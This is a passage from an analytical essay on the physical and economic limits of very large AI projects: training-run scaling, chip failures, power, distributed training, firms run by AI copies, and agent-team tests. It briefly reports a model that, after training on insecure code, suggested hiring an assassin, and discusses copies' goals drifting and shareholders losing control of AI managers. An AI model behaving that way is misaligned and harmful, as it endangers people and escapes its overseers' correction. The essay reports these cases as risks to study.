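| Expert parallelism | The specialized sub-networks, or "experts", that some models have in each layer | When text goes to an expert on another chip |

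A pipeline wastes time at the start and end of each batch, because the last chips have nothing to do until the first ones pass them some work. With $n$ stages and a batch cut into $m$ pieces, each chip is idle for a share of the time equal to

$$\frac{n-1}{n-1+m}$$

Chips in an eight-stage pipeline are idle 47% of the time when each batch is split into eight pieces, and 11% of the time when it is split into 56. Newer schedules remove almost all of this idle time. But smaller pieces give each chip less to calculate for every parameter it fetches.

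Most large runs use synchronous training, in which all the chips must exchange results before any of them takes the next step. A step therefore lasts as long as the slowest chip takes. Suppose each chip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of running slowly in a given step. With 1,000 chips, about 1% of steps are slow. With 100,000 chips, the share is

$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{100{,}000}\approx 63\%$$

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training its model Llama 3, notes that one slow chip could hold back thousands of others.

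### The critical batch size

Data parallelism is the simplest way to use more chips, but every extra copy of the model needs text to work on, so the batch has to grow. The gradient from one batch is an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. A larger sample makes it more precise, but at some point it is precise enough and the extra text is mostly wasted. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation from 2018, in which a step with batch size $b$ improves the model by

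$$\Delta L=\frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1+b_0/b}$$

where $\Delta L_{\max}$ is the improvement from an infinitely large batch and $b_0$ is the critical batch size. A batch of size $b_0$ gets half of the possible improvement, and one ten times larger gets 91%. The larger batch takes ten times the work for 1.8 times the progress.

Beyond the critical batch size, a developer needs more training steps rather than bigger ones, and steps have to happen one after another, so they are the sequential part of the job in Amdahl's law. How much this matters depends on how fast the critical batch size grows as models improve. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it rises with the sixth root of a run's total compute, while DeepSeek's researchers found something close to the cube root. For a run that uses a million times more compute, the batch could be ten times as big under the first rule and about a hundred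 times as big under the second.

### When moving data takes longer than using it

An H100, Nvidia's main AI chip when Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote, can multiply and add about 300 pairs of numbers in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its memory. It stays busy only if it uses each number many times, which requires matrices with at least about 900 rows and columns. Splitting a model among more chips gives each chip smaller matrices, until it spends more time fetching numbers than multiplying them. Moving data between chips over the network causes a similar problem.

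Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches for the best way to divide a training run among chips. They assumed that the run lasts three months, nothing breaks, and the chips sit in groups of eight, with faster links within groups than between them. For ordinary models on H100s, once a run reached about $2\times10^{28}$ operations, efficiency fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. That is roughly 40 times the computing used to train Grok 4, by Epoch AI's estimate. The national project that Berg and Ho imagined, at $2\times10^{29}$ operations, would be ten times this threshold if it used the same chips.

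A developer could still go further by adding chips and accepting less from each. The harder limit comes from latency, the minimum delay in any calculation or message, which extra chips can't reduce. In the simple version of the model there are 100 layers, each of which needs two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. Each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, so a step takes at least

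$$100\times4\times 9\ \mu\text{s}=3.6\ \text{ms}$$

About 2.2 billion such steps fit into three months. At 4 million tokens a step, the model sees $8.8\times10^{15}$ tokens, which by a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter suits a model with 440 trillion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the largest possible run is

$$6\times(4.4\times10^{14})\times(8.8\times10^{15})\approx 2\times10^{31}\ \text{operations}$$

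Money would probably run out first. At September 2024 rental prices, even a run of $10^{30}$ operations would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

These figures date from late 2024, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warned that their simple formulas could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred. The limits depend on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. When they replaced the sixth-root rule with DeepSeek's, the point at which efficiency falls rose from $2\times10^{28}$ to $3\times10^{33}$ operations. They considered the higher figure rather optimistic.

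Hardware and training practice have since changed in ways that raise the threshold. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 puts 72 chips in one fast-linked group instead of eight. In the simulation, linking any number of H100s at similar speeds raised the threshold twentyfold, so groups of 72 should bring part of that gain. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, DeepSeek v3 trained with batches of up to 63 million tokens, about 16 times what the simple model assumes. With the same number of layers, that alone would raise the threshold about 250-fold, although DeepSeek v3 divides each batch among many experts, which reduces the gain. The figure of $2\times10^{28}$ therefore looks too low for a developer in 2026, though it doesn't account for breakdowns.

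### A failure every three minutes

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. During a 54-day period the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, and the other 419 were unexpected, about 78% of them because of confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The average time between unexpected interruptions was

$$\frac{54\times24}{419}\approx3.1\ \text{hours}$$

At that rate a single chip would cause an interruption about once in six years, which is quite reliable. But a million chips with the same failure rate would be interrupted every

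$$3.1\ \text{hours}\times\frac{16{,}384}{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 3\ \text{minutes}$$

Failures don't always rise in proportion to the number of chips. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figures of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips and 2.7 hours for the Llama 3 job, which used 16 times as many chips but failed only about three times as often. The chips and maintenance may have differed between the two jobs, and a developer probably takes more care of its most important run.

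When one chip fails in synchronous training, the whole job usually has to stop, replace the chip, and go back to the last saved copy of the model (a checkpoint). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) puts the time between failures at 18 minutes for Meta's synchronous training on about 100,000 chips. Restarting took up to ten of those minutes, which left 8/18, or 44%, for useful training. Part of the restart also gets slower as chips are added. Opening the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

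A run like this can have diseconomies of scale in the strict sense. Let $R$ be the restart time and let $N$ chips fail every $c/N$ minutes. The run then gets as much done as

$$U(N)=N\left(1-\frac{RN}{c}\right)$$

chips that never fail. With Meta's figures, $c$ is 1.8 million and $R$ is 10. Output peaks at 90,000 chips, which do the work of 45,000. A run on 180,000 chips would achieve nothing, because it would spend all its time restarting. As in Brooks's law, adding more makes the job later.

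The 18-minute estimate may be too pessimistic, though. On a job with about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers a day. If each server holds eight chips, the same rate would mean an interruption every 50 minutes at 100,000 chips. Even if each restart took ten minutes, about 80% of the time would go to useful training.

### Remedies, and errors that stop nothing

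To shorten restarts, Meta keeps spare chips ready, which avoids a wait of up to five minutes for replacements. It also built a tool to find the faulty machine. In tests with about 1,500 failures that engineers caused on purpose, the tool identified the right machine 97.8% of the time.

The larger gain came from letting training continue when part of the system fails. In Meta's new method, each copy of the model runs on thousands of chips and can fail separately. The other copies keep training with a slightly smaller batch while the failed one restarts, fetches the current parameters from other copies and rejoins. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the stall from ten minutes to three, which raises useful training time from 44% to 80% by Meta's figures. In the formula above, the peak moves from 90,000 chips to 300,000. Meta used only 256 chips to check that the method doesn't harm the finished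 model, and extrapolated from there.

Smaller runs lose much less. Meta's job on 32,000 chips spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports 97% for a system at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, over three months on 9,600 chips. It also reports 38,236 plain failures in that period, but they can hardly all have hit that one job, because the remaining 3% of its time would have allowed only about six seconds to recover from each.

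*SPARe* (2026) proposes giving the same work to more than one group of chips, so that the run can lose a group without losing that group's results, and calculates how much duplication gives the shortest training time. It is unclear which remedy is best. *FailBench* (2026) notes that nobody had compared them on the same cluster with the same failures, and offers a test that pairs eight remedies with seven ways of dividing a run.

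Some faulty chips keep running but return wrong results. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions during the Llama 3 period to such errors, and Google estimated that they occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions on the 32,000-chip job to seven machines, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly become enormous. Meta now has machines repeat the same calculation and compares the results.

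### Power and the size of one site

A chip also needs electricity, and few places can supply enough for a very large cluster. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of these three is uncertain. A site can also run many jobs at once, so its capacity is only an upper limit on the size of any single run there.

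Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would rise about sixfold by the spring of 2028. But Epoch AI expects the largest site by then to be Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, with 2,263 megawatts, only 2.2 times as much power as New Carlisle. Better chips will make up part of the difference, and companies may yet announce larger sites, but single sites still seem likely to grow more slowly than they have. Berg and Ho's national project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than three times Fairwater's power.

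Much of the difficulty in building larger systems comes from the electric grid. In the United States, requests to connect over 200 megawatts take more than 55 months to process, and utilities worry about building power lines for an AI company that might go bankrupt. Synchronous training is also hard to supply with power. The Llama 3 report describes tens of thousands of chips raising or cutting their power use at the same moment, for example when they all wait for a checkpoint.

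### Training across several sites

If no single site is large enough, a developer can connect several. Communication slows with distance even within a site. On Meta's network, messages take seven times as long between racks as within one, and 30 times as long between buildings. Engineers therefore use tensor parallelism, which needs constant communication, over short distances and data parallelism over longer ones.

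Epoch AI worked out a plan for a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km fiber-optic network. Light in fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so a signal would cross the whole network in 24 milliseconds. The model would train on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, or 1.8 million steps. Finishing in 100 days would allow about 4.8 seconds per step. With enough fiber, exchanging the gradients would take about 220 milliseconds per step, nearly all of it because of the amount of data rather than the distance. Even if the chips stopped computing during each exchange, the run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about \$410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

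This plan relies on batches of 1.1 billion tokens, a figure Epoch AI extrapolated from a study in which the critical batch size grew with the square root of the amount of training text. If batches could be no larger than DeepSeek v3's 63 million tokens, each step would have to take about 0.27 seconds, and exchanging the gradients would take almost as long as computing them. More fiber could shorten the exchange, but not below the 24 milliseconds that light needs to cover the distance.

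Developers have split training across buildings or data centers on a smaller scale. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single sites up to about a gigawatt and to spread out once they need more than 10 gigawatts.

Another approach is to synchronize less often. In DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, several groups of chips, called learners, start from the same model and train separately on different text for $H$ steps. Each then sends the change in its parameters, and an algorithm updates the shared model, treating the average change as one large gradient. This cuts communication by a factor of $H$. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that in many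 settings DiLoCo matched or outperformed ordinary data parallelism for the same amount of text, with less than a hundredth of the communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) adds that the method still works when only some learners can send updates at a given time.

The original DiLoCo still made every learner wait for the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, removes the wait. A central program combines the results of whichever learners have reported, as long as there are enough of them, and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. Google simulated failures on up to 2.4 million chips and measured the share of the cluster's time that went to useful work:

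| Chips | One learner, everything stops after a failure | One learner, continues without the failed chips | 16 separate learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 96% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 86% |

The simulation assumes one failure per chip a year, several times the rate in Meta's Llama 3 run. It also assumes that a cluster can reorganize itself in tens of seconds, so total output keeps rising with size even in the worst column, unlike in the calculation with Meta's ten-minute restarts. The models trained under these conditions did about as well on tests as ordinary ones. However, Google trained them on only thousands of real chips and reduced the batch to imitate what failures would do to a larger cluster, so nobody has yet shown that the method works on a million chips.

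DiLoCo is also relevant to Robin Hanson's objection that copies of a mind may have no easy way to merge what they learn separately. It merges what its learners have learned with little loss in performance. But this is much easier than merging specialists who have worked apart for months, because DiLoCo's learners train separately for only a short time before continuing from the same shared model.

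### Why a limit on one run is not a limit on one owner

Inference, the use of a finished model, requires far less communication between chips than training does. The chips that run one copy must work closely together, but copies that answer different customers need not communicate. Suppose an owner has a million chips, each copy needs a rack of 72, and a chip fails every three minutes. If a copy takes ten minutes to restart, about three of the 13,900 copies, or 0.02%, are down at any time. With the same failure rate and restart time, a synchronous training run could rarely finish restarting before another chip failed.

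Inference speed is also limited, because text has to pass through the model's layers in order. With Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures of 100 layers and 9 microseconds per multiplication, producing one token takes at least 1.8 milliseconds, which limits output to about 550 tokens a second. Developers can partly get around this by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together. But extra chips generally let an owner run more copies of a model rather than faster ones. The extra copies are useful as long as there are enough separate tasks, but copies working on the same task have to exchange messages, which adds overhead.

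Training is also becoming more like inference. Epoch AI notes that much of the computing in a future 10-gigawatt run would go to generating practice text and to reinforcement learning, in which copies of the model attempt many separate problems and the developer trains it on the results. This work is easier to spread across data centers than traditional training. Using more data centers need not mean more owners. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, cites researchers who say that only around a dozen companies own the data centers in question. Volunteers can also pool their computers over the internet. Epoch AI found that such projects were growing about twentyfold a year, but thinks they are unlikely to gather as much computing as the leading companies this decade.

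A firm limit on the size of one training run would still help rivals. The leader could no longer turn extra money into a larger model, so anyone who could afford a run at the limit could match the size of the leader's model. But the leader could spend the money on experiments or on more copies of its best model, and it would keep whatever advantage those brought.

### Signal delay in very large minds

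The speed of light sets a limit that no change in chips or software can remove. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, asked how large a single mind could be before its parts were too far apart to act together. He compared the time a signal takes to cross the system with the time of one basic operation:

$$S=\frac{\text{length}}{\text{signal speed}\times\text{time per operation}}$$

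A human brain is about 0.1 meters long, its signals travel at roughly 100 meters a second, and a neuron's cycle takes about a thousandth of a second, so $S$ is about 1. When $S$ is much larger, each part performs many operations before signals from the others arrive. Sandberg estimated that a mind working at human speed could extend about 30,000 km before delays slowed it down. That is more than twice the Earth's diameter, so signal delay would not stop such a mind from using every data center on the planet.

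Sandberg's limit on the size of a mind shrinks as the mind runs faster. At 10,000 times human speed, the rate Yudkowsky imagined for software researchers, the limit is 3 km, about the length of a large data center campus. A mind running at that speed could spread over Epoch AI's fiber network only if its parts could tolerate a 24-millisecond delay, equivalent to four minutes at human speed.

Sandberg thought a larger mind could cope by dividing itself into levels, much as the human brain leaves fast reactions to its lower levels. His later post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* describes a hierarchy of subsystems that each stay synchronized internally and exchange results more slowly with the rest. DiLoCo's learners already work this way. The top level would always act on reports that were old by the standards of the parts below it, so it would have to leave urgent decisions to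 them, as Hayek thought planners should leave decisions to the person on the spot.

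## Economists' models of firms run by AI (2025–2026)

The owner of a million chips can run thousands of copies of a model but still has to organize their work. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a version of Google in which AI systems do every job, including the chief executive's. He developed the essay with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and was only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work. Economists have since proposed more formal models but disagree about whether AI will make firms larger or smaller.

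### A company of copies

A firm whose best engineer is software can run as many copies of that engineer as its chips allow. It can also copy a whole team whose members work well together, such as the eight researchers who left Shockley's laboratory, one of Patel's examples. A firm with an AI team that good could put copies of it to work on a thousand projects at once. Patel draws on Gwern's argument that human firms can't replicate themselves, and expects AI firms to do so easily.

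Patel thinks copying AIs will change management even more than engineering. By his figures, Google has about 200,000 employees and 30,000 middle managers. He would replace the managers with copies of an AI version of the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would all have the same goals, which would remove agency costs inside the firm. A central model, "mega-Sundar", would learn from everything the copies saw. They could send it summaries, pass on their internal numerical representations, or have their lessons written into its weights. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

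Patel suggests that Google might reasonably spend \$100 billion a year on computing for mega-Sundar, which is \$500,000 for each of its present employees. But if he is right, a firm could expand coordination by buying chips, whereas Kaldor thought coordination was the one factor a firm could not buy more of.

A footnote in the essay says that copies should perhaps go on exchanging short messages, because condensing a message forces the sender to work out what matters. But condensing also loses information, as it does in human managers' reports, so the claim about miscommunication is harder to accept.

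Patel doubts that one firm must end up running the whole economy. Like Gwern, he thinks a firm's planners need profits and losses as an outside test, and a firm that grew too large could lose that test. He also expects a worse agency problem between shareholders and AI managers, because the managers would know everything about the firm while shareholders would know roughly as little as they do now. That might not keep the firm small, since people already invest in giant companies they don't understand, but it could leave shareholders with little control over it.

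### When central ownership pays

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig compare a business whose headquarters owns every unit with one in which each local manager owns her own, using a chain of cafés as the example. A manager can put effort into learning what her neighborhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort in advance, so she puts in only as much as her share of the proceeds justifies.

Her share follows the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing what a group produces. Each member receives the average of what she adds when she joins, taken over every possible joining order. What a manager adds depends on who owns the ovens. A manager who owns her café can at least run it alone if she joins before headquarters, but one whose café belongs to headquarters can do nothing until headquarters joins.

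Suppose there are $N$ cafés and headquarters can process information about $K$ of them. Let $v$ be the value of a little more effort when a manager works with headquarters on her café alone. Directing the cafés jointly multiplies this value by $\lambda$, the coordination gain. A manager who works without headquarters gets only a share $A$ of it, which measures her local autonomy. Leaving out a term that is the same under both arrangements, her reward for a little more effort is

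$$\Phi v+\tfrac12 A v \quad\text{if she owns the café,}\qquad \Phi\lambda v \quad\text{if headquarters owns and processes it,}$$

where $\Phi=\frac{N-1}{2(N+1)}$ is the weight that the Shapley value puts on her work with headquarters. The $\tfrac12$ appears because she joins before headquarters in half of the possible orders. If headquarters owns her café but can't process it, she gets neither reward. Adding up the rewards of all the managers, central ownership gives them stronger incentives when

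$$K\Phi\lambda v> N\left(\Phi v+\tfrac12 A v\right)$$

Dividing both sides by $K\Phi v$ gives the main result:

$$\lambda>\frac{N}{K}\left(1+A\,\frac{N+1}{N-1}\right)$$

For 100 cafés, the coordination gain has to exceed these values:

| Cafés that headquarters can process | No local autonomy ($A=0$) | Half ($A=0.5$) | Full ($A=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.0 | 7.6 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
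| 100 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

With half autonomy, a headquarters must make managers' effort more than seven times as valuable if it can follow only 20 of the 100 cafés, but only about 50% more valuable if it can follow them all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise this capacity, $K$, because a model can read far more of a firm's records at once than any executive can.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it includes only the managers' incentives. Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns everything, so central ownership can be better even when $\lambda$ is below the threshold.

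This formula includes no penalty for size. If $K$ keeps up with $N$, the threshold falls from $1+3A$ with two units toward $1+A$ with very many, so a larger group is easier to centralize than a small one. But the formula assumes that $\lambda$ is the same however many units headquarters combines and whatever they do, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge is a strong assumption. A café and a shipyard have less to coordinate than two cafés, which can share suppliers and recipes. If joint direction adds only 5% to the value of effort across unrelated businesses, the condition holds only where $A$ is below about 0.05. A project that tried to take over most of the world's output would have to combine many unrelated businesses.

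The model also compares only owning everything with owning nothing. A headquarters that could follow 20 cafés might buy just those 20, and by the same arithmetic it would need a gain of about 1.5 instead of 7.6. Limited capacity would then determine the firm's size without ruling out central ownership.

The model's implications for managers who are AI copies are less clear. Copies with shared goals might work just as hard regardless of who owned the ovens. The limit on how much a center can process would remain, because it comes from communication costs.

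### Knowledge that stays local

The formula assumes that headquarters can learn what the managers know. If it can't, buying the cafés weakens the managers' incentives without improving coordination. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore conclude, as Hayek did, that the people with the knowledge should keep control.

They think AI will make much more of this knowledge transferable, and point out that older software already made some of it transferable. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. But both were chains of similar shops selling goods that a computer could easily count, so they are a fairly easy test of central control.

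Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss several forces against centralization. Some situations are too rare to leave much data, and some customers' tastes are too unusual to predict. Even if AI made every decision, a distant controller could react too slowly, which is why trading firms put their computers next to the exchanges. Contracts between machines would still fail to cover every situation, so local agents might need the authority to act when something unforeseen happened. Governments could block mergers, keep data within their borders or require a human doctor or pilot. Periods of turbulence and innovation may favor local decisions, much as Kaldor's argument implied.

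They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking part of the economy as AI improves, but this is a forecast about technology and doesn't follow from the model. Laws in particular won't necessarily weaken, and a government that feared a dominant project might well tighten them.

### A sudden shift, and mistakes that copies share

Hadfield and Koh see two ways AI could make firms larger. The first is scale. Agents generate data as they work, and developers can use the data to improve every copy in the firm. The second is scope. What a model learns in one industry may be useful in another, and lower coordination costs let one firm keep a wider range of skills.

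The shift to large firms could be abrupt. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge their capabilities or split them up. As it gets cheaper to keep different capabilities together, and as the capabilities valued in different markets become more similar, the modeled economy jumps from many specialized firms to a few large ones that work across many industries.

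A much simpler example shows how firm size can jump. Suppose there are ten industries, and combining the capabilities of any two in one firm gains \$10 million a year but costs \$11 million to manage. Every merger loses money, so the ten firms stay separate. If the management cost falls to \$9 million, every pair gains \$1 million. A single firm with all ten capabilities has 45 pairs, so it earns \$45 million more than the separate firms did. The management cost fell by less than a fifth, and firm sizes would not have changed until it dropped below \$10 million.

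If real economies behave like this, firms' long record of holding small shares of world output is weak evidence of what will happen if costs fall further. Chen, Elliott and Koh's model still ends with a few firms rather than one. Hadfield and Koh add that a firm active in many industries need not have much power over prices in any of them.

Large AI firms would also have a new weakness, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of $n$ managers forecasts demand with a typical error of $\sigma$, and any two managers' errors have a correlation of $r$. The typical error of their average forecast is

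$$\sigma\sqrt{r+\frac{1-r}{n}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 10% and the errors are independent, averaging the judgments of 100 managers reduces the error to 1%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 7.1%, and averaging a million judgments would barely reduce it further. A firm of copies can therefore grow enormously without getting the protection that many independent judgments would provide.

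Hadfield and Koh compare this danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about \$1 trillion off share prices within 15 minutes. The trading programs belonged to many firms, so the crash shows that separate ownership is no protection when machines react alike. Ten companies that rented the same model would share its mistakes just as ten divisions of one company would. The danger comes from relying on one model, and a large owner could reduce it by using several, although exchanging information between different models would probably be harder.

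### Why AI might shrink firms

AI can also make it cheaper to buy from outsiders. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting in markets. But they warn that agents could cause congestion and make prices harder to compare.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, make the most detailed case that AI will break up large firms. In their account, a customer would give a request to an AI system, which would divide it into tasks and send them through a standard protocol to specialist agents. Many small companies would own these agents and compete to supply them. A new specialist would need only one connection, to the protocol. Without the protocol, it might need a separate connection to every existing specialist, so the 101st specialist would need 100 connections.

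A headquarters reduces the number of connections needed in the same way, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use nearly identical arithmetic to argue for centralization. Counting connections therefore can't show whether a firm or a market is cheaper.

Klein and Wieczorek's argument depends more on the cost of checking the work. For a task that involves $k$ specialists, they write this cost as

$$bk^{\gamma}+dqk^2$$

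where $b$ and $d$ are constants. The first term covers checks on each specialist's work, and it grows slowly if $\gamma$ is below 1 because a buyer can reuse the same tests. The second covers checks that the specialists' results agree with one another, and $q$ is the share of them whose results must agree. Take $b=d=1$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $q=0.1$. A task with four specialists costs 3.6 to check, and one with 16 costs 29.6, almost all of it for checking agreement. Klein and Wieczorek accept that their arrangement would fail for work such as bank ledgers, where everything has to match.

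They haven't tested the model, and they assume that $\gamma$ is below 1 without deriving it. They disclose that they founded a company that builds software for this kind of market.

They also do not predict that all firms will shrink. Their argument applies where knowledge changes quickly, as in law, medicine and software. A legal specialist can spread the cost of following new rulings over hundreds of clients, while a firm with its own legal AI must pay the full cost. They expect AI to produce larger firms in logistics and manufacturing, where methods change more slowly.

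The specialist's advantage here is an economy of scale, which a large enough owner could also achieve. A conglomerate with 300 divisions could run one legal service for all of them. But that service would not face the pressure of clients who can leave at any time, which Klein and Wieczorek also count as an advantage of specialists. Their argument is therefore stronger against a medium-sized firm that tries to do everything than against a dominant project.

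### Control without ownership

Smaller firms would also not necessarily disperse power. Klein and Wieczorek themselves expect a few massive companies to run the systems that assign tasks, with many smaller specialists below them. They worry that such a company could gain control of identity, prices and reputation, then charge everyone else for access.

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, explain how this could happen even if the protocol is open to all. The company whose agent receives the customer's request can build its own version of a specialist's service or have its agent choose other suppliers first. It can also learn how to replace the specialist by watching which services customers use and which results they correct. It needs no contract with the specialist to do any of this, and the specialist can't veto it.

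Hydari and Muzaffar think some work will resist change. A company buying an audit wants a licensed accountant to sign it and records that would stand up in court, so they advise specialist firms to keep both under their own control. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) makes a similar point about theories based on transaction costs: cheaper markets make it easier to split work among several companies, but comparing costs doesn't determine who is responsible for the result.

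Like Toyota with its suppliers, an AI project that assigned most of the world's tasks to outside companies could have far more influence than its size suggested. Whether it counted as dominant would depend on whether the suppliers had anyone else to work for.

### The ratio that decides

Both sides accept that AI will lower both internal and market costs, so they disagree about which will fall further. In the earlier example based on Coase, a firm stops growing at $n^*=(m-a)/b$ transactions, where $m$ is the cost of a market transaction and $a+bn$ the cost of the $n$-th internal one. Suppose AI leaves a fraction $g$ of the market cost and a fraction $h$ of the internal cost. The firm now stops at

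$$n^*=\frac{(g/h)\,m-a}{b}$$

The change in the firm's size depends only on the ratio $g/h$. The firm grows if the ratio is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With the numbers used before ($m=10$, $a=2$ and $b=0.04$), the firm would disappear if the ratio fell to 0.2. To grow 160-fold, roughly the growth Amazon would need to produce half of world output, it would need a ratio of about 128. A much smaller ratio would be enough if AI also made internal costs rise less steeply with size, with $b$ falling proportionally more than $a$.

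Nobody has measured this ratio. Klein and Wieczorek propose recording how many hours engineers need to connect each new supplier as the number of suppliers grows, and what a company spends on coordination per task. Those records would cover only the market side, so the ratio would also require matching figures for work done inside firms.

Internal costs may not change smoothly. In the model in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), giving workers enough good AI help can reduce a hierarchy to a single layer, because they no longer need managers to solve their harder problems. But along the way, the best span of control narrows before it widens. Data from firms that have just adopted AI could therefore suggest the opposite of the eventual effect.

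### Copies that learn on the job

The case for larger firms relies heavily on copies of a model sharing what they learn. The copies start out identical, but one that spends a year dealing with suppliers in Brazil will learn things that one in a chemistry laboratory doesn't. Patel's mega-Sundar and the feedback loop that Hadfield and Koh describe both depend on combining this knowledge.

The simplest way for copies to pass on what they have learned is to write it down. If 1,000 copies each wrote a daily summary of 2,000 tokens, the center would receive 2 million tokens a day. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, models in 2025 could read at most roughly 200,000 to 1 million tokens at once. The center could have other copies condense the summaries first, but this would bring back layers of managers, each of which would leave something out, as in Williamson's model. The center could also store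 everything and search it as needed, but this works well only if it knows what to search for.

Another method is to combine the weights. In 2022 Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues showed that developers could subtract a model's original weights from its weights after extra training to capture what it had learned, then add several such differences to the original model. The result could often do several of the new tasks, though usually not as well as a model trained for one of them. The changes can conflict, for example when training for one task raises a parameter and training for another lowers it. In 2023 Prateek Yadav and colleagues proposed reducing such conflicts by dropping small changes and choosing one direction of change for each parameter.

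In 2024 Yadav and another group tested merging on models with up to 64 billion parameters and found that larger models merged more successfully. They combined at most eight models at a time. A firm might want to merge thousands, and the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of copies. If any two copies had a 1% chance of a serious conflict, ten copies would average about half a conflict and 1,000 copies about 5,000. The models in these tests had also learned separate, well-defined tasks, whereas copies at work would learn overlapping and sometimes contradictory lessons.

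Merging copies as often as DiLoCo does would leave them little time to become specialists. Instead of merging the copies, a firm could collect their records and train one new model on all of them. But neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Klein and Wieczorek cite related work in which training one model on very different tasks made it worse at some of them. Sending each task to a specialized part of the model reduces this interference. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues also reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning erased less of a model's earlier ability than training it to imitate examples, even when both methods taught the new task equally well.

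Learning on the job might also change a copy's goals. Hadfield and Koh mention an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it then also suggested that someone with marital troubles hire an assassin. A firm that merged a copy like that into its central model could spread the change to every other copy. To prevent this, the firm would have to test each copy's goals before merging what it had learned, so it would again need the monitoring that shared goals were supposed to make unnecessary.

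This problem reduces a large firm's advantage but doesn't obviously put it at a disadvantage. Separate companies can't merge what their workers know either, and an owner whose copies had drifted apart could run them as separate divisions. The larger effect may come if one developer learns to merge copies reliably before the others do. What each copy learned would then improve all the rest, and the developer with the most copies at work would learn fastest.

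## Controlled tests of AI agent teams (2025–2026)

To measure how much copies of an AI model lose by working together, researchers can give the same tasks to one copy and to a team. Most of these tests date from 2025 or later and use agents, which are language models that repeatedly choose an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, and use the result to choose the next one. The members of a team usually run the same model and work toward the same result. They have little reason to shirk or mislead one another, so most of the loss comes from communication.

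### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first version covered 180 configurations (combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark) on four benchmarks, and the latest covers 260 on six. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration*.

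| Arrangement | How the agents work | Average success | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Three agents work alone, and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralized | Three agents debate for three rounds | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Centralized | An orchestrator gives work to three agents and reviews it, for up to five rounds | 46.3% | 27.7 |
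| Hybrid | As in a centralized team, but the agents can also message one another | 45.2% | 44.3 |

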